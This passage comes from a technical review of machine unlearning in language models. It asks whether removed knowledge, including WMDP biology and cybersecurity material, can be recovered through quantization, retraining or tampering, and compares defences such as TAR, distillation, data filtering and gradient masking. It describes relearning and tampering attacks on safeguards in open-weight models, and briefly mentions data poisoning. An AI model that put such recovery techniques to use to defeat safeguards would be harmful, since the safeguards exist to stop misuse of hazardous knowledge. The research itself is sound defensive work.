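At full precision, both unlearned models looked just like the retrained one. Rounding then restored 80–86% of the original model's advantage, calculated as for repeated sampling. Rounding provides no information about the novels and did not improve the retrained model's score, so the passages must have already been in the unlearned models' weights.

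A model that passes this test may still hold the knowledge. When Zhang and colleagues used larger training steps on the parts of the network most involved with the forget set, both methods kept scores of about 16 after 4-bit quantization. This shows that unlearning had changed the weights enough that rounding did not undo it, but other changes to the weights might still bring the passages back.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

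A tester with access to the weights can also retrain an unlearned model on part of the forget set and measure how quickly the knowledge returns. Deeb and Roger object that this common test lacks a reliable baseline, since nobody knows how fast a model would learn the same material if the knowledge had actually been removed.

Retraining a model to test for hidden knowledge may teach it that knowledge. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that some tests give the model substantial new information, which may make successful unlearning look like a failure.

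When a model is trained on unrelated text, any forgotten facts that return cannot have come from that text. Rybak and colleagues cite several studies in which harmless further training reversed unlearning. But if the facts do not return, the model may still contain them, because the training may not have undone their suppression.

Deeb and Roger's solution is to retrain the model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on others that nobody could infer from them. The village halls in the opening example worked this way. They used four sets of facts:

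| Dataset | Content | How the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Events of the twentieth century and their dates | Pre-training |
| MMLU | Exam questions from subject areas with little overlap | Pre-training |
| WMDP-Deduped | WMDP questions without near-duplicates | Pre-training |
| Random Birthdays | Invented people and their years of birth | Fine-tuning |

They mainly used Llama 3 8B and unlearned each set with gradient difference, RMU or training on random wrong answers. They tuned each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. The unlearning used ordinary sentences, while the retraining and the final test used multiple-choice questions. The change of format matters because unlearning should remove a fact, not just make the model worse at one format.

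For each dataset, they retrained the unlearned model on 628 questions and tested it on another 157. They then repeated the process with a different group of test questions and averaged the two results. Their main measure was

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

For all three methods, the recovery rate was at least 88% on the facts from pre-training, so most of the knowledge that seemed to be gone was still in the weights.

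The 88% recovery rate is not the share of facts that survived, because guessing alone gives an accuracy of 25%. If the original model scored 80% after retraining, a recovery rate of 88% would mean that the unlearned model scored about 70% and kept about 83% of the original's advantage over guessing.

Stronger unlearning did not remove the knowledge. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the historical dates heavily enough to cut accuracy on the retain set to 25%, retraining still restored high accuracy on the dates they had tried to remove. The need to protect other abilities therefore does not explain why removal failed.

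### Why the facts must be independent

Suppose a model has been trained to unlearn a set of historical facts, including that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that Pac-Man came out in 1980. Learning the first fact does not help anyone work out the second. If the model can date Pac-Man far more reliably than by guessing after it is retrained on facts like the first, the date was still in its weights after unlearning.

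The original WMDP questions are not independent in this way, because some are near-duplicates and others test the same skill with different numbers. Deeb and Roger removed questions that looked too similar, which left 785 of the 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity.

Testers can also retrain the model on far more facts if the facts are independent. With related facts, retraining on a few may not undo the suppression, and retraining on many may give away the answers. But not all knowledge can be divided into independent pieces. Deeb and Roger give programming as an example, since learning to write some programs helps with writing others.

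A failure to recover facts may also mean that the tester chose the wrong training settings. Some unlearning methods aim to make later fine-tuning difficult. Deeb and Roger tested one of them, RepNoise, and had to try a wide range of settings before the protected model did as well as the original after the same kind of retraining.

### Facts from fine-tuning are easier to remove

For the invented birthdays, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers fell below 35%. The model that had never learned the birthdays reached only 31% after retraining, so if the original model scored close to 100%, these rates are roughly what complete removal would produce.

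An earlier version of the experiment suggested that retraining could recover the birthdays too. That version accidentally gave a few names more than one birthday, and the result changed when Deeb and Roger corrected the mistake.

They suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial, easily reversed changes to a model. *SoK* likewise describes the knowledge that models acquire for TOFU and MUSE as separate from what they learned in pre-training and easier to control. A method that succeeds on these benchmarks may therefore fail on facts learned in pre-training, which are what developers usually want to remove.

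The evidence for this difference is limited, because Deeb and Roger used only one dataset of fine-tuned facts. Fine-tuned facts also do not always disappear. When Deeb and Roger hid birthdays in one half of the network, retraining brought most of them back.

### Comparing with a model that never knew

An unlearned model can answer a question correctly without having retained the knowledge. It may have guessed, inferred the answer from other facts, picked it up from a hint in the question or learned it during the test. A tester can measure the combined effect of these by running the entire test, including any search or retraining, on a model that was never trained on the forget set. Only the difference between the two models' scores is evidence of hidden knowledge.

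Some sources of above-chance accuracy other than hidden knowledge are easy to overlook. In one of Deeb and Roger's example questions, the options for Juan Carlos's accession are 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978. If the correct year were always one of the middle two, a model could learn that pattern from the retraining questions and score 50% without knowing any dates. A model never trained on the facts would learn the same pattern, so comparing the two models' scores would reveal the problem.

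Feng and colleagues recommend that tests give the model as little new information as possible and account for the task used to measure success. Such tests produce fewer false positives, but a comparison is still needed to show how many remain.

But this comparison takes little compute only when the facts were added by fine-tuning. For TOFU, researchers repeat a short fine-tuning run without the data on the authors to be forgotten. For facts from pre-training, they would have to repeat the pre-training, which is what unlearning is meant to avoid. The benchmarks with the best baseline therefore test unlearning on the kind of knowledge that is easiest to remove.

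Deeb and Roger's independent facts partly avoid this problem, since a model without the knowledge should do little better than guess. But they confirmed that only for the birthdays, using a model never trained on them. Researchers could also pre-train two small models, one with a set of invented facts and one without. This would provide a proper baseline for facts learned in pre-training, but only in models much smaller than the ones developers want to change.

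## Can unlearning be made to last?

When Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts, the models also recovered other, unrelated facts, so the retraining must have undone something that was blocking both.

In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suggest that a single mechanism, which they call an inhibitor, blocks the unlearned facts. On this view, unlearning leaves the facts in the weights and adds a component that suppresses answers in a certain context, such as a question about biology. Training is unlikely to build a separate inhibitor for each fact if one shared inhibitor lowers the loss just as well. Retraining on a few facts then weakens the shared inhibitor, and the other facts return together.

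### Forgetting in layers

If the hypothesis is right, several inhibitors that cover different facts should be harder to undo than one. Qian and colleagues built Layered Unlearning on this idea. The method divides the forget set into groups and adds them one at a time. With two groups, A and B, the model first forgets A while B is still in the retain set, and then forgets both. An inhibitor that covered both groups would damage B and fail the first stage, so the model needs one that is specific to A.

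Suppose, for example, that the model answers correctly when a score is above zero, and that its stored knowledge adds 3 to that score for either group. Each inhibitor subtracts 4 until retraining switches it off.

| Model | Inhibitor for A | Shared inhibitor | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning | none | −4 | −1 | −1 |
| The same, retrained on B | none | 0 | 3 | 3 |
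| Layered Unlearning | −4 | −4 | −5 | −1 |
| The same, retrained on B | −4 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| The same, retrained on A | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In the layered model, retraining on B leaves A suppressed, but retraining on A removes both inhibitors and restores B as well as A. If the second stage had produced an inhibitor specific to B instead of a shared one, retraining on either one would leave the other suppressed.

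Qian and colleagues tested this on two small tasks. In the first, a classifier with 145 weights decides whether a point on a plane belongs to a cluster or to the background. Unlearning makes it treat the clusters in A and B as background. In the second, a one-layer network predicts the next symbol in sequences of three symbols, and unlearning makes it guess after two of them. The table shows accuracy on A:

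| Task | Before unlearning | After unlearning | B relearned, ordinary | B relearned, layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a plane | 1.00 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Three symbols | 0.91 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33 in the second task, so relearning B restored about 74% of the lost accuracy on A after ordinary unlearning and 30% after layered unlearning. Layered unlearning also protected B in that task when A was relearned. On the plane, it protected A when B was relearned, but relearning A brought accuracy on B back to 0.96, slightly higher than in the ordinary classifier.

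The researchers also swapped parts between the two versions of the symbol network. When they put the layered network's attention weights into the ordinary one, relearning B raised accuracy on A only to 0.52. Swapping the weights that convert symbols to and from internal activity made almost no difference. In this tiny network, then, the resistance lies mainly in the attention weights.

The plane task also suggests a simpler explanation for some of the relearning. Knowledge of A returned less readily when the clusters in A and B were far apart, even after ordinary unlearning. A classifier that relearns one region will also change its answers nearby, whether or not it has an inhibitor.

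### A barrier that works in one direction

Qian and colleagues then applied the method to Zephyr-7B, an openly available chat model with seven billion parameters. They divided 735 WMDP questions at random into three groups and unlearned them in the order A, B, C, using RMU at each stage. They retrained the model on one or two groups and tested it on the others, either with multiple-choice questions or with raw text on the same material. These are some of the results, as percentages of multiple-choice questions answered correctly:

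| Retrained on | Tested on | Questions, RMU | Questions, layered | Raw text, RMU | Raw text, layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 43 | 26 | 50 | 36 |
| B | A | 41 | 31 | 48 | 44 |
| C | B | 39 | 34 | 44 | 42 |
| A | B | 41 | 40 | 45 | 49 |
| A | C | 45 | 50 | 49 | 54 |

After retraining on questions from C, the layered model did no better on A than guessing, but retraining on A restored C at least as well as it did after ordinary unlearning. Each group has only 245 questions, so a five-point difference could be chance, but the difference between 43% and 26% is too large for that. A developer using the method would presumably put the material that outsiders are least likely to have in the first group.

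RMU pushes all forget text towards the same random target, which could by itself create a shared inhibitor. To test this, the researchers gave each group its own target. Relearning C still raised accuracy on A to 40%, and the order of forgetting mattered more than having separate targets. When they replaced RMU with SimNPO, the layered version protected less strongly, but in both directions.

Retraining on raw text recovered more of the hidden knowledge than retraining on questions. In a version with four groups, retraining on questions from the last three raised accuracy on A to 31% in the layered model and 47% in the ordinary one. With raw text, the figures were 51% and 55%, so the layered model's advantage shrank from 16 points to 4. It kept a larger advantage on the dates of historical events, where retraining on raw text about C left accuracy on A at 32%, compared with 58% in the ordinary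 model.

Layered Unlearning barely lowered Zephyr's scores on general exam questions, but it needs careful tuning at every stage. The model also has to distinguish every pair of groups, which means 3 pairs for three groups and 45 for ten. Qian and colleagues did not test retraining on unrelated text.

By its own rationale, the method adds further layers of suppression rather than removing knowledge, and someone with enough of the right data can get through them. The raw-text result also shows the risk of testing too narrowly, since a team that had retrained only on questions would have thought the protection much stronger.

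### Changes that retraining hardly reaches

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers a second explanation for why forgotten facts return. It examines how activity inside a model changes, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activity varies most from one piece of text to another. In Llama 3.1 8B, a few dominant components account for most of the variation, and the many minor components each account for very little.

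Unlearning mostly shifted activity along the dominant components. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of that shift, but it reversed much less of the change along minor components. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern with five other unlearning methods. Their explanation is that dominant components represent features many texts share, such as a topic, so retraining examples all push in the same direction along them. Minor components represent details of individual texts, so the pushes along them largely cancel out.

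In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the change along component $k$ that retraining reverses is about

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of activity along the component, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. Suppose $c\,\sigma_k^2$ is 0.5 for a dominant component and 0.005 for a minor one. After ten steps, retraining has reversed 99% of the first change and 5% of the second. The formula also implies that the minor component would catch up after 1,000 steps. Xiao and colleagues argue that in practice it would not, because the cancelling pushes give retraining no consistent direction to follow.

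This account is compatible with a shared inhibitor, which could consist of a shift along a few dominant components. But it leads to a different remedy, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). Before calculating the unlearning loss, the method subtracts the dominant part of the activity $h$:

$$P(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (h \cdot v_k)\,v_k.$$

Here $v_0$ is the direction of the average activity, and the other $v_k$ are the strongest components. If the activity is 10 along a dominant component and 1 along a minor one, only the activity along the minor component remains, so training has to lower the loss by changing it.

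Xiao and colleagues used Deeb and Roger's test, retraining on 80% of the forgotten facts and measuring accuracy on the rest. Their best results came from adding MCU to two existing techniques. MLP Breaking makes the output of certain layers as unlike the original output as possible. Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) removes widely shared directions from each weight update. SAM, short for sharpness-aware minimization, is a rival addition that aims for weights whose neighbours have also forgotten. The table gives accuracy after retraining, except in the first row:

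| Model | WMDP, cybersecurity | WMDP, biology | Historical dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 | 58.8 | 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking and MCU | 52.0 | 57.5 | 49.5 |
| MLP Breaking and CIR | 37.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking, CIR and SAM | 28.5 | 31.4 | 36.9 |
| MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU | 31.6 | 26.4 | 30.9 |

Most of the improvement came from CIR, an earlier method by other researchers. MCU achieved little without it, and SAM did better on cybersecurity. The best models lost at most about a point on general exam questions.

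There is good evidence that the choice of components matters. In the cybersecurity test, subtracting 32 random directions left accuracy after retraining at 37.6%, about the same as without MCU, while subtracting the 32 dominant ones reduced it to 31.6%.

The biology score of 26.4% is close to guessing, as it would be if the knowledge had been completely removed. But it could also mean that retraining failed to recover knowledge that remained. The biology set had only 144 questions, so the model was retrained on about 115 and tested on about 29. Deeb and Roger retrained on 628, and 115 may be too few to undo suppression.

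Xiao and colleagues tried an attack aimed at their own method, MCU. They retrained the model to reproduce the original model's internal activity rather than to give correct answers. Accuracy on the held-out questions reached only 28.7% for cybersecurity and 28.0% for biology. They call this attack stronger because it directly targets the changes MCU makes to that activity. But it recovered less accuracy than ordinary retraining did on cybersecurity and only slightly more on biology, so the result adds little reassurance. They did not test adversarial prompts or rounding of the weights.

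### Flatter minima and coarser steps

SAM is based on the idea that unlearning is fragile because of where training stops. If the loss is low at the final weights but rises steeply around them, a small change to the weights is enough to undo the unlearning.

Suppose the unlearning loss for a single weight is $50x^2$ in one model and $0.5x^2$ in another, where $x$ is the weight's distance from the lowest point. At $x = 0$, both models have forgotten equally well. If retraining then moves the weight by 0.2, the loss rises by 2 in the first model and by 0.02 in the second.

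Shankar and colleagues describe NPO as stopping at a sharp minimum of this kind. Sharpness-aware training instead minimises

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \rho} L_{\text{forget}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

so it judges forgetting by the worst set of weights within a distance $\rho$ of the current ones. Nothing in this loss requires the knowledge to be absent. It asks only that the model should still appear to have forgotten after a small change, and longer retraining can carry the weights beyond $\rho$.

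Xiao and colleagues found that SAM lowered post-retraining accuracy on cybersecurity questions from 37.2% to 28.5% in one combination, but made no useful difference when added to plain gradient ascent or NPO.

Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, looked for a similar effect without changing the loss. They varied the optimizer, the algorithm that turns information about the loss into changes to the weights. Ordinary optimizers use the slope for each weight. More elaborate ones also estimate how the slope changes, and cruder ones keep only its sign. The crudest kind, a zeroth-order optimizer, never calculates slopes at all. It moves the weights slightly in a random direction $u$, compares the losses, and uses an estimate such as

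$$g = \frac{L(\theta + \mu u) - L(\theta - \mu u)}{2\mu}\,u,$$

where $\mu$ is the size of the trial move. Because it measures the loss only at neighbouring points, it in effect minimises an average over the neighbourhood. A narrow ravine has a high average, so this optimizer is unlikely to settle there.

The comparison used NPO to remove news articles or the Harry Potter novels from models in the MUSE benchmark. The models forgot the text about equally well with all four optimizers, which ranged from the elaborate Sophia to a version of the common optimizer Adam that keeps only signs. After the researchers rounded the weights to 4 bits, much more of the text returned in the models trained with ordinary Adam and Sophia than in the one trained with sign-only Adam, and Sophia did worst.

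Zeroth-order training makes a model forget less precisely, so Lang and colleagues combined it with ordinary training in a hybrid optimizer. They report that the hybrid made forgetting more durable on MUSE and WMDP across several unlearning methods, without a loss of quality.

These results show that how a model reaches its weights affects how long forgetting lasts, but they are weak evidence that the knowledge was removed. The MUSE models had learned the material by fine-tuning, which may make it easier to remove than knowledge from pre-training. Lang and colleagues also usually retrained models on part of the forget set and then measured how well they remembered the forget set, so a lower score could also mean that the model relearned the text more slowly.

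*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) studies plateaus in the loss landscape, where the loss hardly changes. It reports that after retraining on 60 samples, Zephyr-7B answered 63% of WMDP biology questions correctly if it had unlearned with NPO alone, and 36% if the researchers had added their protection. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that robustness depends on which weights unlearning changes as well as how far they move. Large changes to weights needed for the retained knowledge can make a model look robust when it is merely damaged. Smaller changes, concentrated on weights that matter mainly for the forgotten material, can last longer.

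### Training against simulated tampering

Developers could also train a model against simulated versions of the retraining they want it to withstand. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a version of this called TAR (tampering attack resistance), meant for models whose weights anyone can download.

TAR starts with a model that has already unlearned the material by some ordinary method. At each step of training, the researchers take the current weights and simulate several attackers who fine-tune the model to recover it. They measure how well the safeguard has survived in each attacked copy, then adjust the weights from before the attack to improve that result. In symbols, training minimises

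$$\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{resist}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_2\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where the average is over the simulated attacks. Working out exactly how each initial weight affects the end of an attack may not be feasible, so the researchers calculate the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it to the initial ones.

The choice of $L_{\text{resist}}$ mattered. When the model was trained to make the attacker's own loss as high as possible, it learned to produce an enormous loss during the attacker's first few steps, after which the attack recovered and succeeded. Rewarding the model for being maximally uncertain about the next token worked better. By the end of that training, the simulated attacks were failing from start to finish.

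Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 attacks that varied in their data, optimizer and settings. Many were unlike anything in the training, and they included some because those attacks had broken earlier versions of TAR. Most unlearning research makes a less serious attempt to anticipate other people's methods. The team reports that the safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, far more than 12 other methods did.

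Qian and colleagues, however, cite 2024 tests by Che and colleagues as showing that no proposed defence, including TAR, had consistently withstood retraining. Testers can reach different conclusions because some defences fail only under certain training settings, as RepNoise did in Deeb and Roger's tests.

Tamirisa and colleagues define success for TAR as making recovery require a lot of computation. They assume an attacker who has limited computing power, for example enough for 500 steps of fine-tuning, and who does not use adversarial prompts. They exclude anyone who could use a significant fraction of the compute needed for pre-training, since that person could train a model without safeguards. TAR also requires a lot of computation, because every training step includes several simulated attacks. Shankar and colleagues report that NPO with sharpness-aware training matches TAR's robustness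 with far less computation.

Sui, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Elastic Robust Unlearning of Specific Knowledge in Large Language Models*, simulate a narrower failure by disabling an internal feature that the model uses to refuse requests. They do this during unlearning, presumably so that forgetting cannot rely on refusal alone. They report that the method maintained 83% performance on WMDP biology after retraining on 1,000 samples.

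### Copying a suppressed model into a fresh one

All these methods start from weights that hold the knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether such a model loses the knowledge when it is trained to behave exactly like a model that never had it. They trained a small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages, until the two models' predictions were nearly identical.

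The outputs of the formerly bilingual model and the English-only model were almost indistinguishable. When the researchers retrained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third network, trained from random initial weights to copy the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Since all three models had behaved alike before retraining, the formerly bilingual model must have relearned Korean quickly because of something left in its weights. An experiment with arithmetic, where the skills to forget were multiplication and division, gave the same result.

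This is a serious problem for methods that train only on outputs, since a model that perfectly imitated one without the knowledge still kept the knowledge itself. The result also suggests distillation as a remedy, which means training one network, the student, to copy the predictions of another, the teacher. If the teacher is an unlearned model and the student starts with random weights, the student has little opportunity to pick up knowledge that the teacher never expresses.

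Lee and colleagues tried this with gradient difference, RMU and a method that makes the model maximally uncertain about the forget set. The student always relearned the forgotten skill more slowly than its teacher did, sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained without the relevant data. The student's resistance to retraining depended on the quality of its teacher. In arithmetic, RMU left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on the skills it should have forgotten and only 62% on those it should have kept, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the uncertainty method, and RMU's student was less resistant.

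Training a student from nothing costs a great deal, so the researchers looked for a compromise, which they call UNDO. They damage the suppressed model's weights $\theta_s$ and then repair the model by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_s + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both equal to 1 the student is completely fresh. In most of the experiments $\beta$ was 0.1. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, a weight of 0.5 with a noise value of 0.2 becomes

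$$0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.212.$$

Most of the damage therefore comes from shrinking the old weight, and the noise adds only a little.

More damage made forgetting last longer but took more computation to repair. For Korean, the improvement was roughly proportional to the extra computation, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably. For arithmetic, the benefit became clear only at about $\alpha = 0.55$. At its strongest, UNDO was as robust as retraining the model from scratch on filtered data, while using 60–80% of the computation and requiring labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data. SAM and RepNoise did considerably worse when the attacker had 500 steps of retraining.

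Of the methods compared here, distillation has the strongest evidence that it removes knowledge, because Lee and colleagues compared distilled models with models that had never learned the forgotten skills. However, they tested only small models and two broad skills, not scattered facts of the kind Deeb and Roger used.

The evidence is weaker for a model that people use. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Google's Gemma 2 2B with $\alpha = 0.25$ and no noise, so they only shrank every weight by a quarter. They then repaired the model with text equal to 0.015% of its original training data. UNDO made forgetting more durable on WMDP biology and cybersecurity under seven kinds of retraining, all chosen by the team. But it lowered scores on general exam questions by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between durability and general ability.

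Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little distillation, and they expect companies with more computing power and the original training data to do better. Many companies already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, so unlearning first would add little to their costs.

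## Can knowledge be confined to a removable part while a model is trained?

Distillation made forgetting last because the student network started with weights that had never held the knowledge. Developers can get a similar advantage during pre-training by leaving out the unwanted material, or by letting the model learn from it but confining what it learns to weights that they can later delete.

### Leaving the material out

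Data filtering leaves chosen material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text relevant to biological threats and then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. The safeguards that Tamirisa and colleagues trained into finished models withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

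If the training data is filtered, the knowledge is strictly absent from the model, because the weights cannot depend on text that was never in the data. The exception is whatever the filter misses. Researchers therefore judge other methods by how closely their results approach those of filtering.

Filtering depends on good labels, which are expensive for a large body of text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The filter removed more than 8% of the training data. Flagging fewer documents would have kept more harmless text but let more hazardous text through.

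Shilov and colleagues suspect that missed documents matter more as models grow. They cite data-poisoning research in which roughly the same number of malicious documents could influence models of different sizes. The comparison is loose because attackers write their documents to change a model, while a stray virology article was written for other reasons.

A filtered model can also use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt. Filtering affects only what the weights hold, so a filtered model with a search tool could still read about a virus and answer questions about it.

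Finally, each filtered training run produces a model with one fixed set of abilities. A developer who wants to offer a model's virology knowledge to a vetted laboratory and withhold it from everyone else has to train two models.

### Controlling which weights learn

Gradient routing avoids some of these problems by controlling which parameters each kind of training data may update. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a mask that depends on the example. In simplified form, the step for weight $i$ on example $x$ becomes

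$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\, m_i(x)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i},$$

where $m_i(x)$ is 1 if the weight may learn from the example and 0 if it may not. Values in between slow the learning down. The mask differs from the gating that Masse and colleagues used in simple networks, which silenced most units whenever the network worked on a task. Here the whole network can still help to predict the text, and the mask affects only what it learns from the result.

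Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs them. Training on the digits 0 to 4 could update only the top half of this code, and training on 5 to 9 only the bottom half. They then trained a separate network to reconstruct the pictures from the bottom half alone. It succeeded with 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same image every time for 0 to 4. A code learned from only one group of digits normally works well for the other group too, so the separation was not trivial.

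For language models, they used a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. Add extra units to some of the network's layers.
2. Train the model from scratch, but reduce or reverse the learning of the original units in those layers on chosen words from the forget set.
3. Delete the extra units, then briefly fine-tune the model on the retain set to repair the damage.

The researchers tested gradient routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was the 20% of stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. When every such story was labeled, data filtering was the most resistant to retraining, and gradient routing did about as well as RMU after correcting for the damage gradient routing did to other stories. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 forest stories. But it also made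 the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew as the researchers routed more text.

### Why unlabelled text ends up in the right place

Gradient routing can beat filtering even when both use the same incomplete labels. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to absorption, an effect in which unlabelled examples mostly update the part of the network set aside for labelled ones.

Suppose the designated units have already learned a lot about viruses from the labelled examples. An unlabelled sentence about a virus then activates those units, and they help the model predict the next word. As with inoculation prompting, training changes the model less when it already predicts a word well, so the rest of the network is under much less pressure to learn the same thing.

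In a model with 303 million parameters, researchers routed only the word "California" to one of the numbers that represent each token inside the network. After training, the words most closely associated with that number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

A comparison with DEMix, an older design, supports the explanation. DEMix gives each kind of text its own expert and uses only that expert to predict it. If a forest story has no label, the forest expert plays no part in predicting it and cannot absorb anything from it. When labels were incomplete, deleting the forest expert made the model better at forest stories, because the other expert had learned from the unlabelled ones and from far more text overall.

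Cloud and colleagues also tried to remove virology from a model with 0.7 billion parameters by routing 20 tokens, among them "virus" and "vaccine". Ablation initially harmed the model's performance more on ordinary web text than on virology text. After a short repair and retraining on two virology documents, the loss was 0.182 higher than before ablation on virology text and 0.032 higher on ordinary text. The model therefore typically assigned the correct token about 17% less probability in virology text and 3% less in ordinary text. This shows that routing a few words can affect performance on a whole subject, but it is far from complete removal, and retraining on two documents is a very weak attempt to recover the knowledge.

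### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. Each layer of a standard language model contains attention weights, divided into groups called heads, and a block of hidden units that processes each position in the text separately. SGTM sets aside a few heads and hidden units in every layer for the forget set. It sorts the training text into three groups and treats each one differently:

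| Training text | Designated weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget | Used and updated | Used but not updated |
| Uncertain or unlabelled | Used and updated | Used and updated |
| Confidently labelled as retain | Switched off | Used and updated |

Switching off the designated weights on some of the retain text teaches the model to work without them. The large middle group allows absorption. After training, developers set the designated weights to zero.

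The original method blocked the training signal at the activations between layers. This also changed the updates to weights further back, and some of the other weights could still learn from the forget set. SGTM calculates all the updates normally and then discards the unwanted ones. In every test that Shilov and colleagues ran, SGTM harmed the model less and confined the knowledge better than the original method.

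### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

In the first test, the researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and aimed to remove its knowledge of Spanish. The designated part consisted of one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each layer. The researchers mixed some of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled text to imitate a classifier that misses them.

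Deleting part of a network can make some tokens far too improbable, which raises the loss even if much of the knowledge remains. To avoid overstating how much knowledge their method removed, the researchers adjusted the overall score of each token in the vocabulary before comparing the models.

When 1% of the Spanish stories had no label, SGTM removed Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter would have, and better than a filter that missed the same 1%. The SGTM model's English was about as good as the filtered model's after 80% of training. SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did at every nonzero error rate tested.

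They also measured how much Spanish leaked into the rest of the network:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in the training data}}.$$

In one run, the training data contained 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After ablation, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. Leakage would be 100% with data filtering, since a filtered model learns normally from anything the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, even though the designated part became a smaller share of the network.

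Measurements of individual updates partly supported absorption. Relative to the size of the weights, unlabelled Spanish changed the designated weights much more than English did, but both languages changed the other weights by similar amounts. The direction of the updates to the other weights may explain why the model learned so little Spanish from them, but the researchers did not measure it.

Spanish and English are also unusually easy to separate, because they share few words. Biology overlaps much more with medicine and chemistry.

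### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The second test used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, of which 3.7% came from biology articles. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, so the labeling errors were realistic, and an article on a disease could contain biology without being labeled a biology article.

Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They expressed the results as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could match the result with 38% less computation, so the aim is a high penalty on biology and a low one on everything else.

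| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5–6% |

The filtered models did better than the ordinary one on general knowledge because they trained on more text about other subjects in place of biology. SGTM learned general knowledge slightly less efficiently. It removed the most biology knowledge and kept more knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter, but much less than the weak one.

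The researchers then retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as the ordinary model. The table shows how many tokens of biology this took:

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after ordinary training | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology. The SGTM model needed about two thirds as many to catch up, while the RMU model needed less than a tenth.

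A model that is worse in general might relearn more slowly for that reason alone. To check this, the researchers stopped training the filtered models early, when their general knowledge was about as good as SGTM's. In this comparison, SGTM took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered model. SGTM's biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that it had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

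These results suggest that SGTM removes knowledge about as thoroughly as filtering, at least in a small model. They do not show that it removes dangerous abilities, because the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text. The models were too small for tests such as WMDP.

SGTM in this form does not solve the problem of the vetted laboratory either. The model was already poor at biology before ablation, with a penalty of 85%, because training had prevented most of the network from learning from biology articles. With looser restrictions, the penalty was 30% before ablation and 88% after. A developer therefore has to balance a more knowledgeable full model against more complete removal.

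### One model with several switches

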